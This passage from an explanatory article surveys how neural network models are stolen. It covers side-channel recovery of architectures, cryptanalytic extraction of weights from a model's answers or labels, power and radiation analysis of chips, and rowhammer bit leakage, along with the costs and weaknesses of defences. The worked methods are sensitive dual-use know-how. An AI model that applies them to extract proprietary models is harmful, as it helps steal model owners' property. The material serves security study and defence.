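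In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. Thirteen of the 18 networks contain concatenate layers, so the 99.91% figure covers the layers' settings but not the connections between them. A wrong guess does not affect the search for later layers, but not knowing the right connections can leave many possible networks. If a network had ten concatenate layers with three plausible inputs each, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to connect it. An attacker who recognises a published design can look up the connections, but one facing a new design has to rely on what networks usually look like.

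The attack also does not recover weights, and the paper reports no test of a rebuilt network. Aysu's claim of a recreated model therefore goes beyond the published experiments. In the same NC State press release, Kurian more carefully refers to the details "we would need to make a copy of the AI model".

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the group's later paper on defence, assumes an attacker who already knows the architecture but still has to extract the weights.

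The attack requires a second chip, which is easy to get in this case because Google sold the Edge TPU on development boards. A manufacturer that designs its own chip and never sells it separately would be a harder target.

### Two attacks without a probe

An attacker can't reach a network in a data centre with a probe, but may be able to rent space on the same machine. In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas exploited the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor often share.

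Software libraries usually compute a convolution by multiplying two large matrices, which they cut into blocks that fit in the cache. The attacker can learn the block size from the library and count the blocks by detecting in the cache when the library starts each one. He can then use the block size and the count to estimate the size of the matrices, which depends on the shape of the layer.

The second convolution of the digit network, for example, uses a matrix with 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 rows. If an attacker knows the number of rows and that the previous layer had 32 filters, they can divide 288 by 32 to get 9, which means the kernel is 3×3. This works best for large layers. On the researchers' machine, the attack could not measure the number of rows exactly if it was 512 or less. For the digit network, the attacker would learn only that 32 times the square of the kernel width is at most 512,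 so the width is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Yan and colleagues watched the cache in two ways. In one, the attacker and the victim share a copy of the library in memory. The attacker removes a piece of it from the cache and later times how fast it loads, since a quick load means that the victim has used it. In the other, they share only the cache. The attacker fills part of it with his own data and checks whether the victim has pushed any out. The researchers tested both on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another published image network, with two common libraries:

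| What the attacker shares with the victim | Library | Candidates left for VGG-16 | Candidates left for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | Either | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Memory and cache | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Memory and cache | Intel MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Cache only | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Cache only | Intel MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row matters most in practice because, as Yan and colleagues note, most cloud providers turn off memory sharing for security, which leaves an attacker only the cache. With OpenBLAS, this restriction did not change the result. Intel's library handles small matrices by a special method, and for ResNet-50 the attack left far too many candidates to try. How well a model is protected might therefore depend on a library its owner chose for speed.

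Even a short list of candidates can be expensive to train. Yan and colleagues assumed that an attacker would train every remaining candidate for two days on a graphics chip at $3 an hour, or $144 each. That comes to about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144. The starting numbers in the table also understate the attacker's task, because they cover only the distinct layers or modules of each network and are based on the assumption that he already knows the number and types of layers.

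*DeepTheft* used power readings instead. Intel processors estimate their own energy use and make the figures available to software, so that operators can manage power. After earlier researchers showed that the readings leak secrets, Linux stopped giving them to ordinary users. Gao and colleagues found that programs inside Docker containers could still read them. (Containers are a common way to keep customers' software apart on a shared machine.)

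They recorded 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and trained a set of neural networks to recognise the layers. They then tested these on 1,152 architectures that had not been in the training set. One trace was enough to recover the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, measured by edits as in *TPUXtract*. For settings such as kernel size and number of filters, the average F1 score was 99.60%. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases found.)

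These results weaken Kurian and colleagues' argument that classifiers trained beforehand fail on unfamiliar networks. *DeepTheft* worked on thousands of new combinations, partly because it calculated the number of filters from the amount of computation instead of choosing from training examples. But its test networks came from the same families and the same random generator as its training networks, and most settings had only a few possible values. The victim also processed 64 to 256 images at a time, so each layer spanned more readings than it would have with a single image.

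When Gao and colleagues took traces from a different Intel processor, the attack's accuracy in recovering the sequence of layers fell to 59.83%. Further training on traces from 100 architectures on the new processor raised it to 97.55%. An attacker therefore needs access to the victim's type of processor in advance, much as the attacker in *TPUXtract* needs a second Edge TPU.

Both cloud attacks target networks that run on ordinary processors, whereas the largest models run on graphics chips and other specialised hardware. Both also require the attacker to share a physical machine with the victim, which the researchers assumed was possible based on earlier work. Neither attack recovers weights, and both, like *TPUXtract*, target image networks. Mohammadi and colleagues say that similar attacks on transformers, the architecture behind language models, remain largely unexplored.

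### What it costs to hide an architecture

To hide a layer's shape completely, an owner would have to make every layer look alike. In the digit network, the three layers that multiply need 2.44 million multiplications in total. Padding each layer with useless work until it matched the largest would raise the total to 6.69 million, or 2.7 times as many. The network would run more slowly and use more power on every image, even when no one was attacking it. Practical defences try to confuse the attacker while adding less computation.

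Kurian and colleagues propose several defenses for the Edge TPU. Dummy operations at random points would shift the layers in the trace, so the attacker's candidates would no longer line up with them. Changing the order of layers from run to run, where the network allows it, would have a similar effect. Running unrelated work at the same time would add noise to the trace. They did not test any of these defenses against their attack.

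Some defences may be hard to put into practice. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues explain that the Edge TPU has no if-then instructions, and that existing defences based on reordering or on disguising numbers cannot run on it. They instead train several versions of a layer's weights and pick one at random on each run. Using three versions of the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image network, increased the time to process an image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. This protects the weights but not the architecture. To assess the defence, the researchers located the individual layers in the traces using methods from earlier architecture attacks.

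An Edge TPU's radiation can also reveal the images it is processing, which *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed.

Reordering adds less overhead on general-purpose microprocessors. *ShuffleV* (2025) changes the order of instructions as a program runs, and added about 10% to the running time of two versions of MobileNet V2. But most work on reordering aims to protect weights. *MACPruning* (2025) describes earlier defences as effective against weight extraction but high in overhead. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports that a standard shuffling routine leaked enough information for attackers to recover the weights, and offers a fix with a small overhead. Shuffling the operations within a layer makes it harder to tell which weight the chip is using at a given moment but does little to hide how long the layer takes, so a defence that works for weights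 may leave the architecture exposed.

Gao and colleagues measured how noise affects architecture recovery. An ordinary web server running on the same machine lowered accuracy on the sequence of layers from 98.13% to 94.77%. Using three traces of each network instead of one raised it to 96.91%. A program that kept the processor under heavy load reduced accuracy much more, from 99.75% to 46.71%. However, that load uses computing power the owner could have sold, and the attacker can again respond by repeating the measurements. If the noise is random, averaging 100 traces reduces it to about a tenth.

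Some defences hide the architecture in the stored model file. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) adds dummy layers and false connections and alters the recorded layer sizes. This may stop someone from reading the architecture in the file. A probe picks up the work the chip does, so false layers help against it only if the chip spends time computing them.

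In a data centre, the operator can often remove the attacker's access. Docker's security team acknowledged Gao and colleagues' report in July 2023 and planned a fix for that September. Gao and colleagues also checked twelve types of Amazon virtual machine and found that half already blocked the power readings. An operator can defend against *Cache Telepathy* by giving each customer a separate part of the cache, though this reduces speed somewhat. A camera maker cannot remove the attacker's access after selling the camera, because the attacker owns the device and can measure it for as long as he likes.

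## How can the weights be worked out from a model's answers?

In the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker sends the victim model inputs he chooses and calculates its weights from the answers. This doesn't require a probe or a shared machine.

An attacker can work out a ReLU network's weights from its answers because the network is *piecewise linear*. The graph of ReLU is two straight lines that meet at zero, one flat and one rising. Everything else in a fully connected ReLU network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition. If the attacker changes an input gradually in one direction, the output follows a straight line until the sum inside some neuron crosses zero, where the line bends. Each bend normally comes from a single neuron, and how sharply the output bends in different directions depends on that neuron's weights.

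### One neuron and three measurements

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron, f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 10). The attacker knows none of these numbers, but he has found the input p = (2, 1), where the sum inside the neuron is zero. He takes a small step d from p and the same step in the opposite direction, then calculates f(p + d) + f(p − d) − 2f(p). If the output followed a straight line through p, the result would be zero, because the output would rise on one side by as much as it fell on the other. If the line bends at p, the result measures the change of slope.

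| Step | f(p + d) | f(p − d) | f(p) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along x | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 along y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 along both | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The first two results are in the ratio 3:4, like the weights. The third shows whether the weights have the same sign. If the weights were 3 and −4, the first two results would not change, but the step along both would give 0.2. The actual result is 1.4, the sum of the other two, so the signs match.

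The attacker now has the weights up to scale, which is enough because the outgoing weight can make up for the scale. The bias follows from the position of the bend. The sum is zero at p, so b must be −(3×2 + 4×1) = −10 on the same scale.

The method also works when the network has thousands of other neurons. Close to p, the others all stay on straight stretches, which cancel out. For instance, adding 5x − 7 to f would change most of the outputs in the table but none of the results.

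### From one neuron to a whole network

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this idea to networks with several hidden layers. Its attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and sees the output to 64-bit precision.

To find the bends, the attacker first picks a random line through the space of inputs and compares the slope of the output at two points on it. In the small example, he might hold y at 1 and vary x. At x = 0 the output is 0 and the slope is 0, and at x = 4 the output is 12 and the slope is 6. Straight lines extended from these two points meet at x = 2, and one more query there confirms the bend. If the output doesn't match the predicted value, there is more than one bend between the points, and he searches a shorter stretch. The architecture tells him how many neurons to look for. He needs to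 find well over 620 bends (about 128 × ln 128) to come across each of 128 neurons at least twice by chance.

At each bend the attacker measures the ratios of the neuron's weights, but he doesn't yet know which layer the neuron is in. Carlini and colleagues treat every bend as if it came from the first layer. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while a deeper neuron's ratios vary from place to place, so the attacker keeps the ratios that repeat. If he knows that the layer has 32 neurons, he can stop once he has 32 sets of ratios. Knowing the architecture helps much more with a convolutional layer, because the attacker then knows which weights are zero and which are copies of one another. For example, the first layer of the digit network has 21,632 neurons but only 320 weights.

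To defend against this step, Kurian and Aysu train the network so that neurons in a layer have similar weights, which makes it hard to tell which neuron causes which bend. A network trained this way resisted extraction in a 48-hour test, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that grouping the neurons differently defeats the defence.

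The attacker still has to find out which side of its bend each neuron is active on. The functions 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 10) and 2·ReLU(−3x − 4y + 10) bend in the same place by the same amount. They differ only by 2(3x + 4y − 10), a linear term that other neurons could supply. If the layer is no wider than its input, the attacker can usually find a change to the input that affects only one neuron, and see which direction of change affects the output. In wider layers this may be impossible, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. The architecture determines how many combinations there are, about a million for 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256.

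In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) credit Canales-Martínez and colleagues with removing this obstacle in 2024. The 2024 method, called the "neuron wiggle", pushes a neuron in each direction from its bend and takes the side where the output changes more as the active one. The work then grows as a fixed power of the network's size (in *polynomial time*) instead of doubling with every neuron. Later in 2024, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues found in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that measuring the ratios had become the slowest part. They also found that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons, such as those between networks of different sizes.

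Once the attacker has recovered a layer, he can calculate its output for any input and treat the next layer as if it were the first. The next layer is harder to recover, though. He can no longer change its inputs one at a time, because they are the outputs of the previous layer. About half of those outputs are also zero at any point, so he can work out only some of a neuron's weights from one bend and has to combine results from several bends.

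Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to spoil the recovery of the third. They therefore calculate where a neuron's bends should lie, find the real ones nearby and correct the weights before moving to the next layer. An attacker who knows the architecture knows how many layers remain.

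The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker doesn't have to search for bends. If 32 neurons feed one output, he has to find 32 weights and a bias, which he can do by solving 33 linear equations from 33 suitable queries. He has counted the 32 neurons by this stage, so knowing the architecture beforehand would tell him almost nothing new.

Jagielski and colleagues made the attack practical for networks with one hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues compared it with their own newer attack on such a network, with 784 inputs, 128 neurons and about 100,000 weights. The older attack used 1.2 million queries and produced a copy whose output could be wrong by as much as 34. The newer one used 3 million queries, took less than an hour, and produced a copy whose worst error was about 0.00000004. At a tenth of a cent per query, those 3 million queries would cost about $3,000.

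Carlini and colleagues needed roughly 370,000 queries to extract a network with two hidden layers and about 4,000 weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues later fully extracted deeper networks, also from numerical outputs (*Navigating the Deep*, 2026).

### Working from labels alone

An owner could respond by returning only the top label. The attacker then has no slopes to measure, because the label stays the same until it changes to another. But the boundary where it changes is made of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets the switching point of a neuron. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, narrows the gap between them until he reaches the boundary, and follows it to a bend. In the two-input example, suppose he finds bends at (2, 1) and (−2, 4). The line through them is 3x + 4y = 10, which gives him the ratio 3:4 again.

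In *Hard-label cryptanalytic extraction of neural network models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack that can in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy of a model from its output labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 weights, but its running time can grow exponentially. In 2025, Carlini and four co-authors presented another label-only attack, which they said ran in polynomial time.

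A copy made from labels may also have the wrong confidence, which could make it less useful for membership inference. Multiplying all of a model's logits by three never changes its top label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't detect the difference. But it does change the probabilities. With logits of 2 and 1, a model gives its first answer a probability of 73%, and with 6 and 3 it gives 95%.

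*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges the claim about running time. That claim depends on finding bends for every neuron in a reasonable number of queries, but some neurons rarely switch between active and inactive. If a neuron is inactive for a fraction *p* of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a neuron that is inactive for one input in a million, that is about one pair in 500,000.

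Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks to recognise digits and items of clothing. In each layer, they looked at the neurons that switched between on and off least often, and found that these switches became exponentially rarer with depth. An attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off without changing anything. But a neuron that is always on (a *persistent* neuron) passes a changing value to the next layer, so an attacker who misses it gets later weights wrong.

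Their remedy is to recover the effect of a neuron that never switches from the bends of the next layer. Such a neuron has no visible bend of its own and behaves like plain multiplication and addition, so its effect shows up in those later bends. The copy matches the victim model as long as the persistent neurons stay on. This holds for nearly all inputs, but not all, so the copy is not functionally equivalent to the victim.

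There were also practical obstacles. Carlini and his co-authors left out of their experiment the time needed to sort bends by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks. Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the time to sort 2,000 bends from about 847 hours to about a minute. They then recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, from labels alone. This took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, or about 800,000 for each of the layers' 2,572 weights. At a tenth of a cent per query, the attack would cost $2.1 million.

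In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo report what they believe is the first full extraction of trained deep networks from labels, without looking inside the victim. Their method finds the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, so finding them usually takes no further queries. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but agreement on real pictures could be different.

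Carlini and his co-authors had also added a complete demonstration to their paper, but Ito and colleagues point out that its target was an artificial network whose weights were not learned from data. This matters because persistent neurons are a problem in trained networks. The 2026 work answers much of the challenge for small networks, but it doesn't show that the effort stays manageable as networks get deeper.

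In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partly recovered weights with further training on the victim's labels. Their attack could read the victim's internal values, which a real attacker could not do. Even so, on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their copies agreed with the victim only 56% and 58% of the time. Agreement reached 98.9% to 99.9% on their smallest artificial networks, but they warn that even such high agreement doesn't prove that an attacker has recovered the weights.

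### Finding the architecture along the way

All the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the architecture. For a fully connected network, an attacker who doesn't know it only has to find the number of neurons in each layer, and Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (September 2026), consider that problem solved by earlier methods. They study convolutional networks, where the attacker also needs the kernel size, stride, padding, number of filters and pooling.

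Suppose the attacker knows that the digit network takes 784 pixels and returns ten scores, but knows nothing about the layers in between. At a first-layer bend, he measures the effect of each pixel and gets 784 numbers. Because the neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, 775 of the numbers are zero, and the other nine form a 3×3 square. A fully connected neuron would normally give non-zero numbers across the whole image, so the attacker learns that the layer is convolutional with a 3×3 kernel.

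Max pooling adds another type of bend, where two values in a block tie for largest. The list of numbers is then the difference between two copies of the same filter, one of them shifted. In the digit network, when the tied values are side by side, this difference covers a rectangle three pixels high and four wide. The attacker gets the other settings by comparing many lists.

| What the attacker compares | What he learns | First convolution and pooling of the digit network |
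|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between the starting points of two squares | Stride | 1 pixel |
| Whether the image's edge cuts off any squares | Padding | None cut off, so no padding |
| How many different sets of values the squares contain, ignoring scale | Number of filters | 32 |
| Largest shift between two tied copies, divided by the stride, plus 1 | Width of the pooling block | 1 ÷ 1 + 1 = 2 |
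| Smallest distance between pairs with the largest shift, divided by the stride | Pooling stride | 2 |

Average pooling produces no ties, so Liu and colleagues recognise it from blocks of equal values that appear when they work back from the next layer. Bends from deeper layers could confuse all these comparisons, because their lists combine several patches. The attacker filters out these bends by checking whether the values repeat in the same proportions. After recovering one layer's settings and weights, the attacker moves to the next layer.

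Liu and colleagues recovered every setting in all the networks they tested, whether they used logits or labels. Two of the networks, including a version of LeNet-5, came from earlier attacks and had 5×5 kernels and 2×2 max pooling throughout. The researchers built another network with a mixture of kernel sizes, strides, padding and pooling. It has only about 800 weights and classifies 89.3% of test digits correctly.

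Recovering the architecture as well as the weights took little extra work. For one network with two convolutional layers, recovering the weights from logits took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. The architecture step used about 214,000 of the same queries and 17 seconds of computing.

For networks like these, the measurements an attacker makes to get the weights also reveal the architecture, so he does not have to steal it first. Knowing it in advance would save him seconds, whereas *TPUXtract* takes hours to recover each layer.

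But the two methods suit different networks. Liu and colleagues assume a simple chain of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. Nearly all the networks that Kurian and colleagues tested have more complicated connections, so Liu and colleagues' method, as published, doesn't cover them. Those networks are also much larger than any whose weights have been fully recovered from answers. A stolen architecture could still be useful, but the attacker would have to get the weights another way, such as by measuring the chip or training a substitute.

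### What keeps these attacks from deployed models

Jagielski and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can be fast for every network. The networks in their proof that need *p*ᵏ queries have a flat output almost everywhere, so the attacker has no bends to work from. Persistent neurons cause a milder version of this problem, and they occur in networks trained in practice.

Checking whether a copy matches the original network is NP-hard. The proof uses two networks that give different outputs only when the input solves the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Finding an input on which the networks differ therefore means solving that problem.

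Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result that many common training methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to learn a random network. This limits distillation more than attacks that use bends, because the result applies to methods that learn from noisy averages over data, whereas an attacker looking for bends uses exact answers to inputs he chooses.

The three results may not apply to trained networks. In practice, limited precision is a more immediate obstacle. The bends in a large network lie close together, so the attacker has to take tiny steps. With steps of a millionth, the 0.6 in the first example shrinks to 0.000006, which the owner can hide completely by rounding answers to four decimal places.

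In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja stopped the 2020 attack by rounding the model's answers to the nearest 2⁻³¹, which changed them by about one part in ten billion. But where bends are far apart, an attacker can take larger steps, and the owner then has to round more coarsely to stop the attack. Rounding scores also does nothing against an attack that needs only labels.

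These attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any number as input, to many decimal places. An ordinary image file has 256 shades per colour, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gets its images from a camera, the attacker has even less control, unless he can bypass the lens. Many chips in small devices also calculate in 8-bit whole numbers, which makes the model's output change in steps instead of along straight lines.

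The networks in the published attacks are small:

| Source | Year | What the attacker sees | What he recovers | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 2019 | Logits | One hidden layer, 100,000 weights | 1.2 million | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2020 | Logits | The same network, far more precisely | 3 million | Under an hour |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Labels | A network with 100,000 weights | – | Several hours |
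| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Labels | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5, 2,572 weights | 2.1 billion | 12.65 hours |
| Ito and colleagues | 2026 | Labels | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Logits, architecture unknown | A network with two convolutional layers | 1.5 million | About 3 minutes |

In 2026, Chen and colleagues also tried their attack on a network with about 935,000 weights. They recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, without their signs, but they used the victim's internal values to find the bends. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and large language models have billions. Language models also multiply values that depend on the input by one another, so their outputs don't follow straight lines between bends. Researchers have, however, extracted a single layer from some commercial language models by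 a different method. None of the attacks in the table has recovered a commercial image classifier that accepts ordinary photographs.

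## Can the weights be read from the hardware instead?

An attacker with a probe over a chip can work out each layer's weights as well as its shape. The chip multiplies by every weight, and its power use and electromagnetic radiation depend slightly on the numbers it handles. The attacker can exploit this dependence with *correlation power analysis*, which cryptographers developed to read secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

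### Guessing one weight at a time

A chip stores numbers in binary, and the power it uses depends on how many of the binary digits are ones. To find a weight, the attacker guesses its value, multiplies the guess by an input he knows and counts the ones in the result. He repeats this for many guesses and inputs, and keeps the guess whose counts correlate best with the power he measured.

Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The chip calculates 5, 15, 25 and 35. In binary, these products contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones, and the attacker's power readings are 12, 14, 13 and 13.

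| Guess | Products | Ones in each product | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 1 |

The guesses 5 and 10 tie because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are ones. The tie usually breaks at the next step, when the neuron adds the product to a running total. If the total was 1, a weight of 5 would give 6, 16, 26 and 36, which have 2, 1, 3 and 2 ones in binary, while a weight of 10 would give 11, 31, 51 and 71, which have 3, 5, 4 and 4. The first weight of a filter is harder to identify because there is no earlier total to add its products to. Many attacks count the digits that change when a new total replaces the previous total, instead of counting ones.

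The attacker can only make these predictions if he knows the architecture, because it determines which input the chip multiplies by which weight and which products are already in the total. For example, a filter in the first layer of the digit network adds nine products, but a fully connected neuron in the same place would add 784. The attacker also needs the architecture to calculate the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture, either because it is public or from an earlier attack such as *TPUXtract*.

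Working through the weights in order makes the search small. If each of the 18,496 weights in the digit network's second convolution has 256 possible values, the attacker tests about 4.7 million guesses. Testing every combination of values would take 256¹⁸⁴⁹⁶ guesses.

### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, used this method on neural networks running on two microcontrollers, small processors of the kind found in wearables and surveillance cameras. They removed the chips' packaging to show what a well-equipped attacker could measure, then sent known random inputs and recorded the chips' radiation. They had no training data and did not know the architecture. They worked out the number of layers and neurons and the activation functions from the timing and pattern of the signal, then used correlation to recover the weights one layer at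 a time. The 2018 preprint, *CSI Neural Network*, reports recovering values to within about 0.01.

These attacks used the same kind of measurement to recover both the architecture and the weights, in the order the claim about model theft describes. But the networks were small, and the processors were much simpler than a graphics chip. A graphics chip does thousands of multiplications at once, so when an attacker tries to read one weight, all the other multiplications add noise to the measurement.

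*Kraken* targets tensor cores, the parts of an Nvidia graphics chip that multiply small matrices in one step. In the network tested, each stored result depended on four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero, so the result depended on only one weight, which has 256 possible values. The chip also multiplied that weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the combined signal of all 16 results.

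The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces, 300,000 and 100,000, both far below the millions that *BarraCUDA*, a 2025 attack on simpler parts of a graphics chip, needed. They did not recover the second layer. Its inputs are the first layer's outputs, so an attacker can't set them to zero as easily.

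The same researchers also tried to read weights from Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, using an antenna behind glass and 100 cm from the graphics chip. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed that the attacker knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 candidates for each weight. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. This is evidence that the signal carries some information about the weights, but the researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

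An attacker may not need all the weights of a language model. Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA, and only those are secret. But an attacker can't freely choose a language model's internal inputs, because the model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers recommend metal shielding against attacks from a distance. They suggest shuffling the operations or disguising the numbers with random values to protect against a nearby probe.

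### Why a network is harder to read than a cipher

Most of these attacks recovered only a few weights or the first layers. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues asked whether the method could recover a whole trained network. They simulated an attacker who sees, without noise, how many bits change at each step. For comparison, they ran the same kind of attack on AES, a widely used cipher.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
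|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The figure for AES is the number of traces needed to recover the exact key, while the figures for the networks are the number needed to make a copy as accurate as the original, even if some weights are wrong. Depth seems to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on a graphics chip, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

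One cause is that the data vary less and less as they pass through a network. Correlation works only if different inputs produce different signals. A cipher scrambles its data, so the values stay varied, but an image classifier has to give thousands of cat pictures the same answer. If the input to a weight is zero for every picture, the weight has no effect on the signal and the attacker can't recover it. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

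Earlier researchers often tested their attacks on untrained networks with random weights and random inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that such networks represent trained ones poorly, because the numbers inside them soon overflow or shrink towards zero. Real images also worked better than random inputs. Since a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image, the attacker can choose the position where the inputs vary most. The attack on VGG-11 succeeded when the position was chosen this way, but failed with one fixed position even with 40,000 traces.

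Rounding is the other cause. The networks in the study use 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1 but about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Suppose the attacker is choosing between weights of 0.5 and 0.5005, and the input is 1. If the running total is zero, the chip stores a different number for each weight. If the total is already 8, the exact results are 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip rounds both to 8.5, so the two weights produce the same signal. Totals tend to grow as a neuron adds more products, so for the later weights in a long sum, neighbouring guesses give the same result for almost every input.

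Even 150,000 noise-free traces therefore left some weights wrong in the eight-layer network. But rounding also makes these errors less important. If the chip computes 8.5 with either weight, a copy with the wrong one will usually behave like the original. ReLU removes other errors by replacing every negative number with zero.

A working copy therefore needs far fewer traces than an exact one. With 5,000 traces, the copy of the eight-layer network was about as accurate as the original, which classified 84.45% of test images correctly. Adversarial examples prepared on the copy also worked about as well as those prepared on the original. Qaiss and colleagues call such a copy functionally equivalent, meaning only that it does about as well as the original on these two tests.

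### What noise does to the attack

Noise increases the number of traces the attack needs. Qaiss and colleagues measured noise in the same unit as the signal, the number of changed digits. With a standard deviation of 4, about 200,000 traces were enough to make a working copy of the eight-layer network. With 8, the attack needed about 400,000, and with 16, even 800,000 were too few.

To make the noise realistic, they adjusted it until their simulation matched the published results of *BarraCUDA*, at a standard deviation of 850. They then simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0. The attack recovered only 33.9% of the 864 first-layer weights exactly, and 1.74% of those in the second layer.

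An attacker could reduce the noise by repeating each measurement and averaging the results. Noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so reducing it from 850 to 4 would take about 45,000 repetitions. For 200,000 inputs, that comes to roughly 9 billion traces. Recording them at 100 traces a second would take nearly three years, and this network is much smaller than ResNet-18.

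These results might be too pessimistic for some devices. The noise estimate comes from one earlier attack, and *Kraken* has since extracted more information from each trace. Qaiss and colleagues tested only 16-bit numbers with fractional parts, and they leave open whether networks that use whole numbers are easier to read. For deep networks, though, the loss of variety in the data would remain a problem even with perfect equipment.

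An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can still use them. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, gave the rest random weights, and trained the network on labelled images. The more layers they recovered, the less training data they needed to match the victim's accuracy.

### Training a substitute around leaked bits

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) takes this idea further by starting from scattered bits of the weights, obtained from a computer's memory without a probe. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim model. He knows the architecture and has about 8% of the training data, but can't see any of the model's answers.

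Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows. Reading some rows over and over can disturb a neighbouring row and flip bits in it, an effect called *rowhammer*. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits next to it, so an attacker whose data sit beside the victim's can infer some of the victim's bits by watching which of his own flip.

For ResNet-18, the attack recovered the first bit of about 90% of the weights. In an 8-bit weight, the first bit shows whether the weight is negative. If it is not, its value lies between 0 and 127, and a second bit narrows that to 0–63 or 64–127. A leaked bit is useful only to someone who knows which weight it belongs to, so this attack also depends on knowing the architecture.

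Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute with the same architecture. They fixed the weights they knew completely and kept the partly known ones within their possible ranges. Training minimised the error on the attacker's images plus a penalty, λ × (distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges), where λ sets the penalty's strength. They compared the result with a substitute that had the same architecture and the same amount of training data, but no leaked bits.

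| Task and victim model | Victim's accuracy | Architecture only: accuracy / fidelity | With leaked bits: accuracy / fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 72.68% / 73.59% | 89.15% / 90.64% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 89.96% | 70.9% / 71.52% | 84.67% / 86.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-50 | 69.7% | 32.81% / 33.97% | 59.8% / 64.11% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 99.05% | 98.67% / 98.01% | 99.57% / 98.77% |

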